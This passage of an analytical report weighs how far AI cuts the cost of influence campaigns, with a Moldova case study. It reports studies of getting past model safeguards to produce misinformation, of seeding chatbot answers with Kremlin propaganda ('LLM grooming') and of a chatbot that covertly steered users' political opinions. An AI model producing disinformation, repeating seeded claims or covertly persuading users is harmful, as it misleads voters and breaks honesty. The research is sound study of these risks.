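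A persona also has to hold a conversation. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London tested whether small models can do this when run on a single powerful laptop, where no company can monitor them. Four such models each played eight political characters, from far left to far right, and replied to 180 discussions on an online debating forum. They produced 11,520 replies and never refused. A small model graded how well each reply fitted its character, and the typical score was a little over four out of five. The score depended little on which model wrote the reply. The replies became more extreme when the models had to answer a counter-argument.

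These results are weaker than they sound. All the replies were short and in English, no person checked the grades, and the grading model was one of the four that wrote the replies. Olejnik posted nothing online and did not measure persuasion. The test shows that anyone with a good laptop can generate thousands of comments in character for little more than the price of electricity. It doesn't show what a whole campaign costs, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out. An operator still needs accounts that platforms don't delete, and followers for those accounts.

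The larger saving would come from automating the operators. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a "malicious AI swarm", a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards a common goal while varying what they write. The agents adjust to people's reactions, spread across platforms and need hardly any supervision. One sponsor could then run thousands of personas. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this would remove the limits on cost and speed that held back operations staffed by people, such as the Internet Research Agency's.

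This is mostly a projection. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say they separate what others have documented, such as deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan and India, from what they expect. In the October 2026 paper on Africa, two of the same researchers and their new co-authors found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale. They expect people and models to work together first, with the models supplying volume and translation and the people supplying judgement, local knowledge and accounts that others already trust. If they are right, campaigns will cut their wage bills before they can eliminate them, and the last staff they let go will be those who know the target country.

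### Do AI companies' safeguards raise the price?

Training a model to refuse requests for propaganda should make influence campaigns more expensive. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, April 2026), published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, measured how often eight models produced misinformation when testers tried to get round their safeguards. The rate ranged from 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for an open-weight model whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed.

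Safeguards therefore differ greatly, but an attacker needs only one model that complies. The average across companies matters less to a small state than the weakest safeguards on any model good enough for the job. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also conclude that building a disinformation system now takes fewer resources than defending against one. They may be right, but their scores count how often a model complied and do not measure what either side spends.

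A model's refusal may barely hinder an influence campaign. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* reported that the company had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person later used it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The refusal did leave a trace, which helped OpenAI's investigators describe a much larger effort.

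### Audiences, money and people on the ground

Distribution has become cheaper only in the sense that software can post more often than a person can, and getting noticed is no cheaper than before. In the February 2026 report, OpenAI compared social media posts that one operation had generated in a single batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The company thought the main reason was probably how popular the accounts already were, and that the use of AI was not decisive. A sponsor can generate a thousand posts in an afternoon, but still has to build, buy or rent an account with a following.

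The Burke Institute campaign fits this account. Its posts typically drew few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations from one to six by how far they spread beyond their own accounts.

About six weeks later, OpenAI reported a much more successful Russian operation, which it named Dark Clark. The company rated it Category Five, higher than any operation it had disrupted before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and, in some cases, to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them make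 campaign content with it.

Dark Clark's main asset was the people it hired. Its operators ran a fake research centre and employed staff in Latin America who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but a model could not have supplied local researchers who worked in good faith.

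There are reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI matters little to a campaign's success. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and the operators may have written their propaganda with another company's. OpenAI also sells AI, so it has an interest in finding that AI was not decisive. Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' reports to a boss, and people tend to exaggerate in such reports.

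Cheap text can also lower the cost of distribution when editors are short of copy. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, describes an Iranian operation that invented journalists, offered articles under their names to real publications and placed almost 100 of the articles. Good writing got them into outlets that already had readers. An editor with a tiny newsroom in a small country may be especially glad of a free, well-written article.

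Generative AI has done least to reduce the cost of funding people and organising offline work. A sponsor who wants organisers, protesters or a friendly party must find people willing to take the money, get it to them past banks and sanctions, and trust them not to pocket it or talk about it. A model can draft the messages and keep the accounts, but it doesn't reduce the payments, which are still the main expense.

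Large operations also still employ many people. The Chinese user's progress reports described an operation that had at least hundreds of employees and thousands of fake accounts and ran AI models on its own machines. Some employees forged documents, and others posed as American officials to frighten critics of the Chinese government.

### Has AI changed how these campaigns work?

The AI companies' reports consistently describe influence campaigns using AI for office work and short texts. Chinese and Russian users of Google's models mostly did research and looked for technical help, according to a January 2025 Google report that Hanhijärvi cites. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who produced comments and images about American technology debates. Members of the Russian Rybar network used ChatGPT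 to translate articles and write batches of comments. Accounts that seemed to come from different parts of the world then posted the comments.

Hanhijärvi, whose data run to September 2025, concludes that AI has so far only supplemented Russia's methods. Russian operators rely on tools that anyone can buy or download, because Russia cannot spend much on developing its own. China has its own strong models, and leaked papers from the company GoLaxy describe messages written for individual users. But Hanhijärvi finds that Chinese operators have not comprehensively changed their tactics either, and that most AI-assisted campaigns from both countries drew few real people. OpenAI's cases from 2026 mostly fit these findings, although Dark Clark clearly reached more real people.

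Olejnik objects that the best operators would never appear in such reports. In a summary for King's College London, *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), he argues that a careful spy agency uses open-weight models, because a company's security staff can notice and expose operators who use models on its servers. The Chinese effort that ran models on its own machines supports him, but Russian operators have kept using public chatbots with little concern for secrecy, and DC Weekly's operators even published the evidence. The public record therefore probably understates the use of AI by careful operators. It is less likely to miss a campaign that reaches many people, because wide reach attracts investigators whatever tools the operators used.

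### How much cheaper is the whole campaign?

If content takes up a share *c* of a campaign's budget and AI cuts the cost of content by a fraction *r*, the whole campaign becomes cheaper by

saving = *c* × *r*

The table applies a 90% cut in content costs to three invented campaigns that each cost $1 million before AI. Its last column shows the limit, where content costs nothing.

| Content's share of the old budget | Cost with AI | Saving | Campaigns the old $1 million now buys | The same, if content were free |
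|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $820,000 | 18% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | $550,000 | 45% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | $280,000 | 72% | 3.6 | 5 |

In the top row, even a perfect and free model would increase what the sponsor can do by only a quarter, because most of the money goes on things that AI has hardly changed. Such a campaign, built on payments to organisers and politicians, is about as dangerous as it was in 2021. The bottom row describes campaigns like the Pravda network, or a swarm of commenters with no local partners. These have become several times cheaper, but they have mostly failed to find real readers.

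The calculation leaves out two ways AI could matter more. Sponsors may use the money they save on articles for the stages that still cost money, for example by hiring more organisers. Cheap text may also give them access to channels they once had to pay for, as the Iranian operators found with their invented journalists.

Lower costs also change which countries are worth targeting. Suppose a sponsor values influence over a small country's election at $500,000 and over a large country's at $5 million. If either kind of campaign costs $1 million, only the large country is worth targeting. With AI, the campaign that is 80% content costs $280,000, so the small country becomes worth targeting too. The campaign that relies on payments still costs $820,000, which is too much to justify targeting the small country. The small country therefore gets a campaign it would not otherwise have had, though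 this kind has so far reached the fewest people.

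## Do AI-made messages reach people and change their minds?

AI has cut costs most for campaigns that consist largely of content. A sponsor gains from such a campaign only if people see the content, believe it and act on it. Researchers have measured belief well, reach patchily and action hardly at all. A rough formula keeps these steps apart:

votes changed = voters × share reached × share of those persuaded × share still persuaded on polling day

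The share of votes a campaign changes is the share of voters it engages, times the share of those it persuades, times the share of those who stay persuaded until polling day. The campaign fails if any of these shares is close to zero. Suppose a country has 1.5 million voters. If a campaign draws 2% of them into a persuasive exchange, persuades one in ten of those, and a third of those stay persuaded until polling day, it changes 1,000 votes. Producing a hundred times as much text helps the sponsor only if it raises one of the shares.

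### Output and audience

Operation Overload, the Russia-aligned video network, has increased its output. Reset Tech, a non-profit, and Check First, a Finnish software company, counted 230 separate videos, pictures, fake websites and other items in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, nearly four times as many a month. The researchers attribute the growth to free AI tools, according to Gilbert's WIRED article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

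The size of the audience depended heavily on where the material appeared. More than 600 Telegram channels shared it, as did automated accounts on X and Bluesky. But on TikTok, 13 accounts drew three million views before the platform demoted them. That figure is hard to interpret, because a view can last a second and doesn't show whether the viewer lived in the target country or believed the material.

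The operators also tried to reach the audiences of news outlets. From September 2024 they sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 newsrooms and fact-checking organisations, about 700 each, asking them to check the fakes. Gilbert explains that they want a real news outlet to show the material, even labelled as fake. A large newspaper can filter out such emails, but a three-person fact-checking team in a small country loses working hours to them even if it publishes nothing.

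Contractors have a commercial reason to seek Western media attention. In 2025, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency studied the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies behind Doppelgänger, and found that its contractors counted such attention as success. A worried article in a Western newspaper can therefore help a contractor show its client that the money was well spent, even if no voter changed their mind. This may explain why a campaign can run for years with few readers. Exposing a campaign warns the public but may also help the contractor keep its funding.

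### What one article can do

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six short articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, write articles on the same topics. They asked people whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

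Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not make their intended point. When the researchers excluded those two, the difference in agreement between readers of GPT-3's articles and readers of the real propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

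A model could thus already write propaganda about as well as professional propagandists, as Wack and colleagues later found in a study of DC Weekly. But the gain of 19 percentage points does not predict what a campaign would achieve. People read the articles because they were part of the survey, and they answered straight afterwards. Few of them probably had firm views on subjects such as medical supplies in Syria.

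### What a conversation can do

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*) measured how much this adds to persuasion, using 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average.

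Persuasive chats moved opinion an average of 9.4 points more than a control condition. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage was 52% with GPT-4.5.

A sponsor does not need the largest model to get these results. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average.

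The models persuaded mainly by packing their replies with factual claims, and this made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people initially opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive, but a sponsor that doesn't care about the truth has no reason to check the claims.

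Elections are a harder test because many voters have already chosen a side. Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments before three national elections and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Each American participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a 2025 commentary in the same journal). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025).

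Chatbots moved opposition voters more in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, among some 2,300 Americans, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

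The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. The shift on the ballot measure was probably larger because almost every American had a settled opinion of Trump, while few had one about psychedelics. If so, a referendum on an unfamiliar question is an easier target than a contest between famous politicians.

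None of these experiments took place in a small state or used a language with few speakers. Poland is the closest match because it is a regular target of Russian campaigns, but it has about 37 million people. In Georgian or Armenian, a model's arguments may be clumsier and less convincing, but voters may also find fewer sources in their own language to check them against. It is not known which of these effects matters more.

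### Skilled persuaders and real actions

The 2026 follow-ups compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered large prizes. The AI still moved British participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI.

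The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This limit matters for covert campaigns because a fake persona that writes 300 words in a second is obviously not human. An AI posing as a person therefore has to give up much of its advantage over people. It would still argue about as well as a trained debater, and a sponsor could run far more of these personas than it could hire debaters.

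Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

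A foreign sponsor might therefore do better by stirring up sympathisers than by trying to convert opponents. This is consistent with the many Russian campaigns that exploit a country's existing divisions. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and it may be much harder to persuade people to join a protest or change their vote.

### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

All of these experiments steered people into a conversation about a chosen political subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government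 payment to everyone), but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open chat moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the open chat gained 21 percentage points, while the hidden persuasion gained 1, which they could not distinguish from zero.

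Velez and colleagues' chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. This happened even though the topic touches on jobs and money, and the researchers added features partway through the study that encouraged people to talk about the economy.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still less than a fifth of the open chat's. Passing remarks are a weak form of persuasion, and the hidden-persuasion conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open chat. Participants also found the altered chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a pushier version would probably have driven people away.

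The experiment imitated a company that secretly steers its own product, which few foreign sponsors can do. A fake persona on Telegram can bring up politics at any time, whereas the product had to wait for an opening. But strangers can ignore the persona, which hasn't spent four weeks helping them plan trips as the product had. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what a foreign campaign would achieve. It also gives good reason to distrust forecasts that multiply a laboratory effect by a country's population.

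Persuasion also fades. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, then measured their opinions again three weeks later. The table shows the result alongside the follow-ups from the other studies.

| Experiment | Time until the second measurement | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
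| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, as Vargiu and Nai report it | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, against human experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last of these, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The topics and methods differ too much for the table to give a precise rate of decay. But a campaign's effect on voters probably mostly fades by election day if it reaches them a year before, and fades little if it reaches them in the final week.

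Vargiu and Nai point out that participants in both 2025 studies heard one chatbot make its case unopposed, whereas during an election campaign parties, journalists and relatives all compete to be heard. They add that people can avoid sources they dislike.

### The sceptics and the conversational agents

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued early on that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that demand rather than supply limits how much misinformation people consume. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and see little that is false. The minority who consume a lot of misinformation go looking for it and could already find plenty, so extra material competes for the same limited attention. They calculated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable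 content to tip the balance towards misinformation.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, compared predictions about AI's effects with what happened in the elections of 2023 and 2024. They concluded that the predicted effects had not appeared, and that other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, had mattered far more. They add that AI can't supply a source's reputation, which matters more to a video's impact than its quality does. For example, a blurry clip shared by the BBC has more impact than a perfect one from an ordinary user.

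The argument accounts well for failures such as Spamouflage's. But the sceptics say that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they cannot rule out a larger effect elsewhere. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could matter more where few messages circulate. A country with two or three independent newsrooms working in its main language may be closer to that situation.

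The other reply to the sceptics is that AI can hold conversations with people. In 2023, Simon and colleagues set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, because it was "entirely speculative at the moment". Experiments have since shown that a conversation persuades people better than a message does. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper on expert persuaders also cites reports that covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

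Simon and Altay accept that chatbots can persuade, but stress the cost of getting people to talk to them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used two survey experiments and a simulation to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people. Their estimate was $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They still judged the present threat to be small, because campaigns cannot easily get large numbers of people into such conversations, but they expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

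Conversational agents persuade more of the people who talk to them, and a sponsor no longer has to pay somebody to write each reply. But the sponsor still has to find people willing to talk to an agent for several minutes, whereas an advertisement needs only a glance.

### When a chatbot repeats the propaganda

A sponsor can avoid that problem if chatbots that people already use repeat its claims. Hanhijärvi suspects that the Pravda network works this way. It copies material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, and The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers, and 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites, according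 to Ridl, a website on Russian affairs.

NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately trying to get its claims into chatbots' answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). People call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. The American Sunlight Project had issued a similar warning a month earlier, Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. The evidence of intent is circumstantial, mainly that few people read the network's sites.

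Another research team tested four chatbots later that year and found little sign of grooming. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) reports that the chatbots only occasionally referred to Kremlin-linked sites, and attributes those references to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have covered little or not at all. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and if the only pages that match a question belong to the Pravda network, the chatbot may use them.

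Both tests were small, and the later team calls its own a preliminary audit. The results also depend on the questions asked. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had pushed, and a chatbot is most likely to find the network's pages when asked about those. NewsGuard's figure of a third therefore applies to those 15 stories and is weak evidence of how often chatbots repeat Russian claims in general.

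The two explanations can both be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research which found that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. The difference mainly affects the remedy. AI companies can block the sites of a known network that is seeding chatbots. But if the problem is a lack of good sources, another network can fill the same gap, and somebody has to publish reliable pages instead.

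Small languages probably have more of these gaps. Dozens of newsrooms may check a false story about a prominent American within days, but one about a district mayor in Moldova might never be fact-checked in Romanian, let alone in Gagauz, the language of a small minority in the south. A chatbot that searches for the mayor's name could then find only the false version.

Even a heavily covered election can have a data void for a day. On 20 October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. The next morning, Google's Gemini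 and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the allegation.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote that analysis, thinks it is unclear whether the group was targeting chatbots or simply benefited from them. NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico. Voters who ask that question have usually heard the rumour already and want to check it, so a wrong answer misleads people who are being careful, rather than spreading the story to people who had never heard it.

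So far, fairly few chatbot conversations are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Broader conversations about politics, policy or social issues made up nearly 6%. The figures cover one company's users in one country, and habits may differ where people trust their national media less.

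### From opinions to votes

Nobody has measured how many votes a foreign campaign changed with the help of AI. The best indirect evidence, reviewed by Simon and Altay, comes from ordinary political advertising in the United States. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. If parties with large budgets and real candidates achieve so little, a foreign sponsor with fake accounts should usually achieve less.

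However, American general elections are among the hardest in which to change votes. Most voters are loyal to one party, and both parties spend so much that each new advertisement competes with many others. The Canadian and Polish experiments suggest that voters elsewhere may be easier to persuade. A foreign sponsor may also face fewer rival messages in a small country with young parties and little campaign money.

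A sponsor also needs to persuade fewer people to sway a small electorate. At Chen and colleagues' prices, persuading 7,500 people, or 0.5% of an electorate of 1.5 million, would cost $360,000 to $555,000. Persuading the same share of 30 million voters would cost $7.2 million to $11.1 million. These figures assume that the price per voter is the same in both countries and that a hidden sponsor can reach people as easily as a legal campaign can, which is doubtful. Still, many more sponsors could afford the smaller sum.

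## What did AI add to Russia's campaigns against Moldova?

On 20 October 2024, Moldovans voted on whether to write the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution. Yes won with 50.4%, a margin of about 10,500 out of nearly 1.5 million votes. If 5,300 Yes voters had voted No, the amendment would have failed. Changing that many minds would have cost less than $400,000 at the price per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for chatbots. Moldovan police say that a Russian-backed network spent $39 million buying votes that year.

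Few influence campaigns are this well documented. Investigators have some of the network's leaked accounts, journalists worked inside it undercover, and foreign observers followed the next election closely. These sources make it possible to roughly compare what the network spent on messages with what it spent on people.

### Cash in 2024

The network belongs to Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman who lives in Moscow. In 2023 a court in Chișinău sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison over a fraud that took about $1 billion from Moldovan banks. The Constitutional Court banned his party the same year. *A Vote at the Fault Line of Europe*, Martinescu's July 2026 study for the Foreign Policy Centre in London, describes how Shor's associates set up one replacement party after another. Four of these parties formed the Victory Bloc, which held its founding congress at a Moscow hotel in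 April 2024.

According to the police, the network moved its money through an app owned by Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under Western sanctions. More than $24 million arrived in October 2024 alone. *What You Need to Know About the Election in Moldova*, by EDMO, an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that over 130,000 people were paid. If the two figures describe the same payments, the average recipient got about $300, more than the average monthly pension in Gagauzia, the autonomous southern region where Shor's network was most active.

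The number of people the network paid was therefore about twelve times the referendum margin. Nobody knows how many recipients voted as asked, or how many would have voted No without payment, so the comparison doesn't prove that the payments nearly changed the result.

The campaign also relied on cash online. That autumn, Meta removed a network of about a dozen fake Russian-language news brands that offered followers money, food and concert tickets, according to DFRLab's *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (2024). Maia Sandu, the pro-EU president, won a second term in a run-off on 3 November, largely because of votes from Moldovans living abroad.

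### Inside the network's accounts

In 2025 somebody leaked records of the network's expenses, budgets and messages, which Moldovan journalists verified. Martinescu analysed a sample from March to May 2024, some months before the vote. It records almost €4.7 million in expenses over two months, but these include the Shor family's costs as well as political ones. Many entries cover hotel rooms, VIP airport lounges and beauty salons for Moldovan politicians visiting Moscow.

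Media spending is a small part of what Martinescu found. A production centre paid €185,000 to a Russian media producer and €46,000 to a former head of music at Channel One, Russia's main state television channel, which together make up about 5% of the €4.7 million. The true share could be higher because the sample is partial.

Other files cover the local organisation and name coordinators for every district in Moldova. In Taraclia, a poor district in the south, the planners scheduled 44 meetings in 26 towns and villages over eight days in the summer of 2024. They listed local organisers with their phone numbers and expected about 600 activists. These figures come from plans, and attendance may have been lower. A language model could have drawn up the timetable, but the network still had to find, pay and supervise an organiser in each village.

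### The 2025 campaign moves online

Moldovans elected a new parliament on 28 September 2025. The governing Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), which Sandu founded, won 50.2% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The pro-Russian Patriotic Bloc came second with 24.2% and 26 seats.

Moldova's police chief told the BBC before the vote that Shor's campaign had shifted its focus from money in 2024 to disinformation in 2025. Several organisations tried to measure the change. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the Romanian think tank Expert Forum and the Moldovan election-observer group Promo-LEX both found networks of fake TikTok accounts, and Google removed channels from YouTube. EDMO's *3rd FACT Elections Newsletter* describes how Context.ro, a Romanian investigative outlet, looked for accounts that relied on AI video. *24/7 Russian Propaganda Blitz Hit Moldova Before the Elections*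 (Kaňuchová, 2025) gives a broader count of AI-made videos from FACT, a monitoring hub that includes Expert Forum and Context.ro.

Two other counts cover particular operators. DFRLab's *Paid to post* traces accounts run by people Shor's network paid. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, which G7 governments use to share findings on foreign interference, logged material from known Russian operations.

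| Who counted | What they found | Period | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Forum | 100 inauthentic TikTok accounts | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 13.9 million |
| Context.ro | 128 TikTok accounts, nearly all using AI video, with over 6,000 clips | Two months of summer 2025 | No total |
| FACT | 9,900 AI-made TikTok videos | 1 to 23 September 2025 | Over 93 million |
| Promo-LEX | 500 fake TikTok accounts | Three days | 1.3 million |
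| DFRLab | 253 accounts of paid posters, with 28,708 posts | Autumn 2024 to September 2025 | 55.4 million |
| G7 mechanism | Over 450 items from Russian operations | November 2024 to October 2025 | No total |
| Google | Over 1,000 YouTube channels removed | From June 2024 | No total |

The counts cannot be added together because several probably include the same accounts. Only Context.ro and FACT counted AI-made material separately, so the other figures are a poor measure of what AI added.

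The 128 TikTok accounts that Context.ro identified published less than one clip each per day, so one person with a phone could have kept up any single account. AI saved labour because so many accounts were running at once. About a third of the clips carried disinformation or inflammatory messages, including a false claim that the election would be cancelled. The accounts also posted over 50,000 comments in two months, according to EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova’s elections*. Context.ro could not establish whether the accounts belonged to Operation Overload, the Russia-aligned video network.

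### Who was watching?

The AI-made videos FACT counted drew 93 million views, or about 9,400 each, while the paid posters DFRLab studied averaged about 1,900 views per post. The AI-made videos may have done better because FACT counted only the last weeks of the campaign, when interest was highest. DFRLab's total covers almost a year and includes Facebook and Instagram.

Moldova had about 1.4 million social media accounts at the start of 2025, so 93 million views would mean roughly three a day for each account. That is possible on TikTok, where people see dozens of clips in a sitting. But Martinescu and Dima (2026) warn in *A Data Driven Analysis* that bots, paid boosts and AI content all inflate such numbers, and use views only as a rough guide. TikTok reported removing more than 100,000 fake accounts and blocking over two million fake likes before the vote.

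Some of the largest audiences were also mostly people who could not vote in Moldova. The G7 mechanism found that the Russian group Storm-1516 had the widest reach of the operations it tracked. One of its videos, with English subtitles, appeared to show people destroying ballots cast for the opposition and drew at least five million views on X. Another, which drew 2.7 million, told English speakers that Moldova had banned men aged 25 to 50 from leaving the country. Such videos may still damage Moldova's reputation abroad.

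Storm-1516 also set up at least 45 fake news sites for Moldovan and Romanian readers. Other operations that used AI found few readers or viewers. Operation Undercut's videos, made with AI voices and images, attracted little engagement, and hardly any real people responded to the Pravda network's sites. When X removed Undercut's Moldovan accounts on 22 September, cheap content helped the operators get a new set running within 24 hours.

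Restmedia, an English-language site that attacked Sandu, had the same division of costs. The non-profit Reset Tech concluded that AI had generated all of the site's content, but Restmedia's operators still paid "engagement farms" in Africa to spread the articles on X.

Chatbots gave one false story a little extra reach. Operation Overload fabricated a BBC report claiming that thousands of dead people had voted by absentee ballot in 2024. NewsGuard found that ChatGPT repeated the claim, and that 50 TikTok accounts had spread it, drawing just over 50,000 views.

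### Paid people with ChatGPT

In 2025, reporters from the BBC and the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă joined Shor's online network undercover. According to the BBC's *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe*, a coordinator offered the BBC reporter 3,000 lei ($170) a month to post on TikTok and Facebook. Trainers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT but told them not to use too much AI, so their posts would feel "organic".

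The network's coordinators trained recruits with videos during the day and held an audio call at eight each evening. They assigned tasks through Telegram bots, which also collected links to the finished posts so that the coordinators could work out each person's pay. Recruits had to copy hashtags exactly but put the message in their own words. ChatGPT makes rewording almost free, but the network still paid real people with their own phones, who could film videos and run accounts that looked local. Even so, most of the accounts had disappeared from the platforms by the time DFRLab published its findings.

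The network had recruited about 200 of these posters by August, not all of them active. At $170 each, they were paid at most $34,000 a month in total. When writers are paid this little, using AI saves a sponsor little money, and the saving is smallest in poor countries.

### How much of the spending could AI replace?

Nobody has the full budget for either year. The table lists the main sums reported by the police, the intelligence service, journalists and researchers, and how AI could affect each.

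| Spending | Amount | Could AI replace it? |
|---|---|---|
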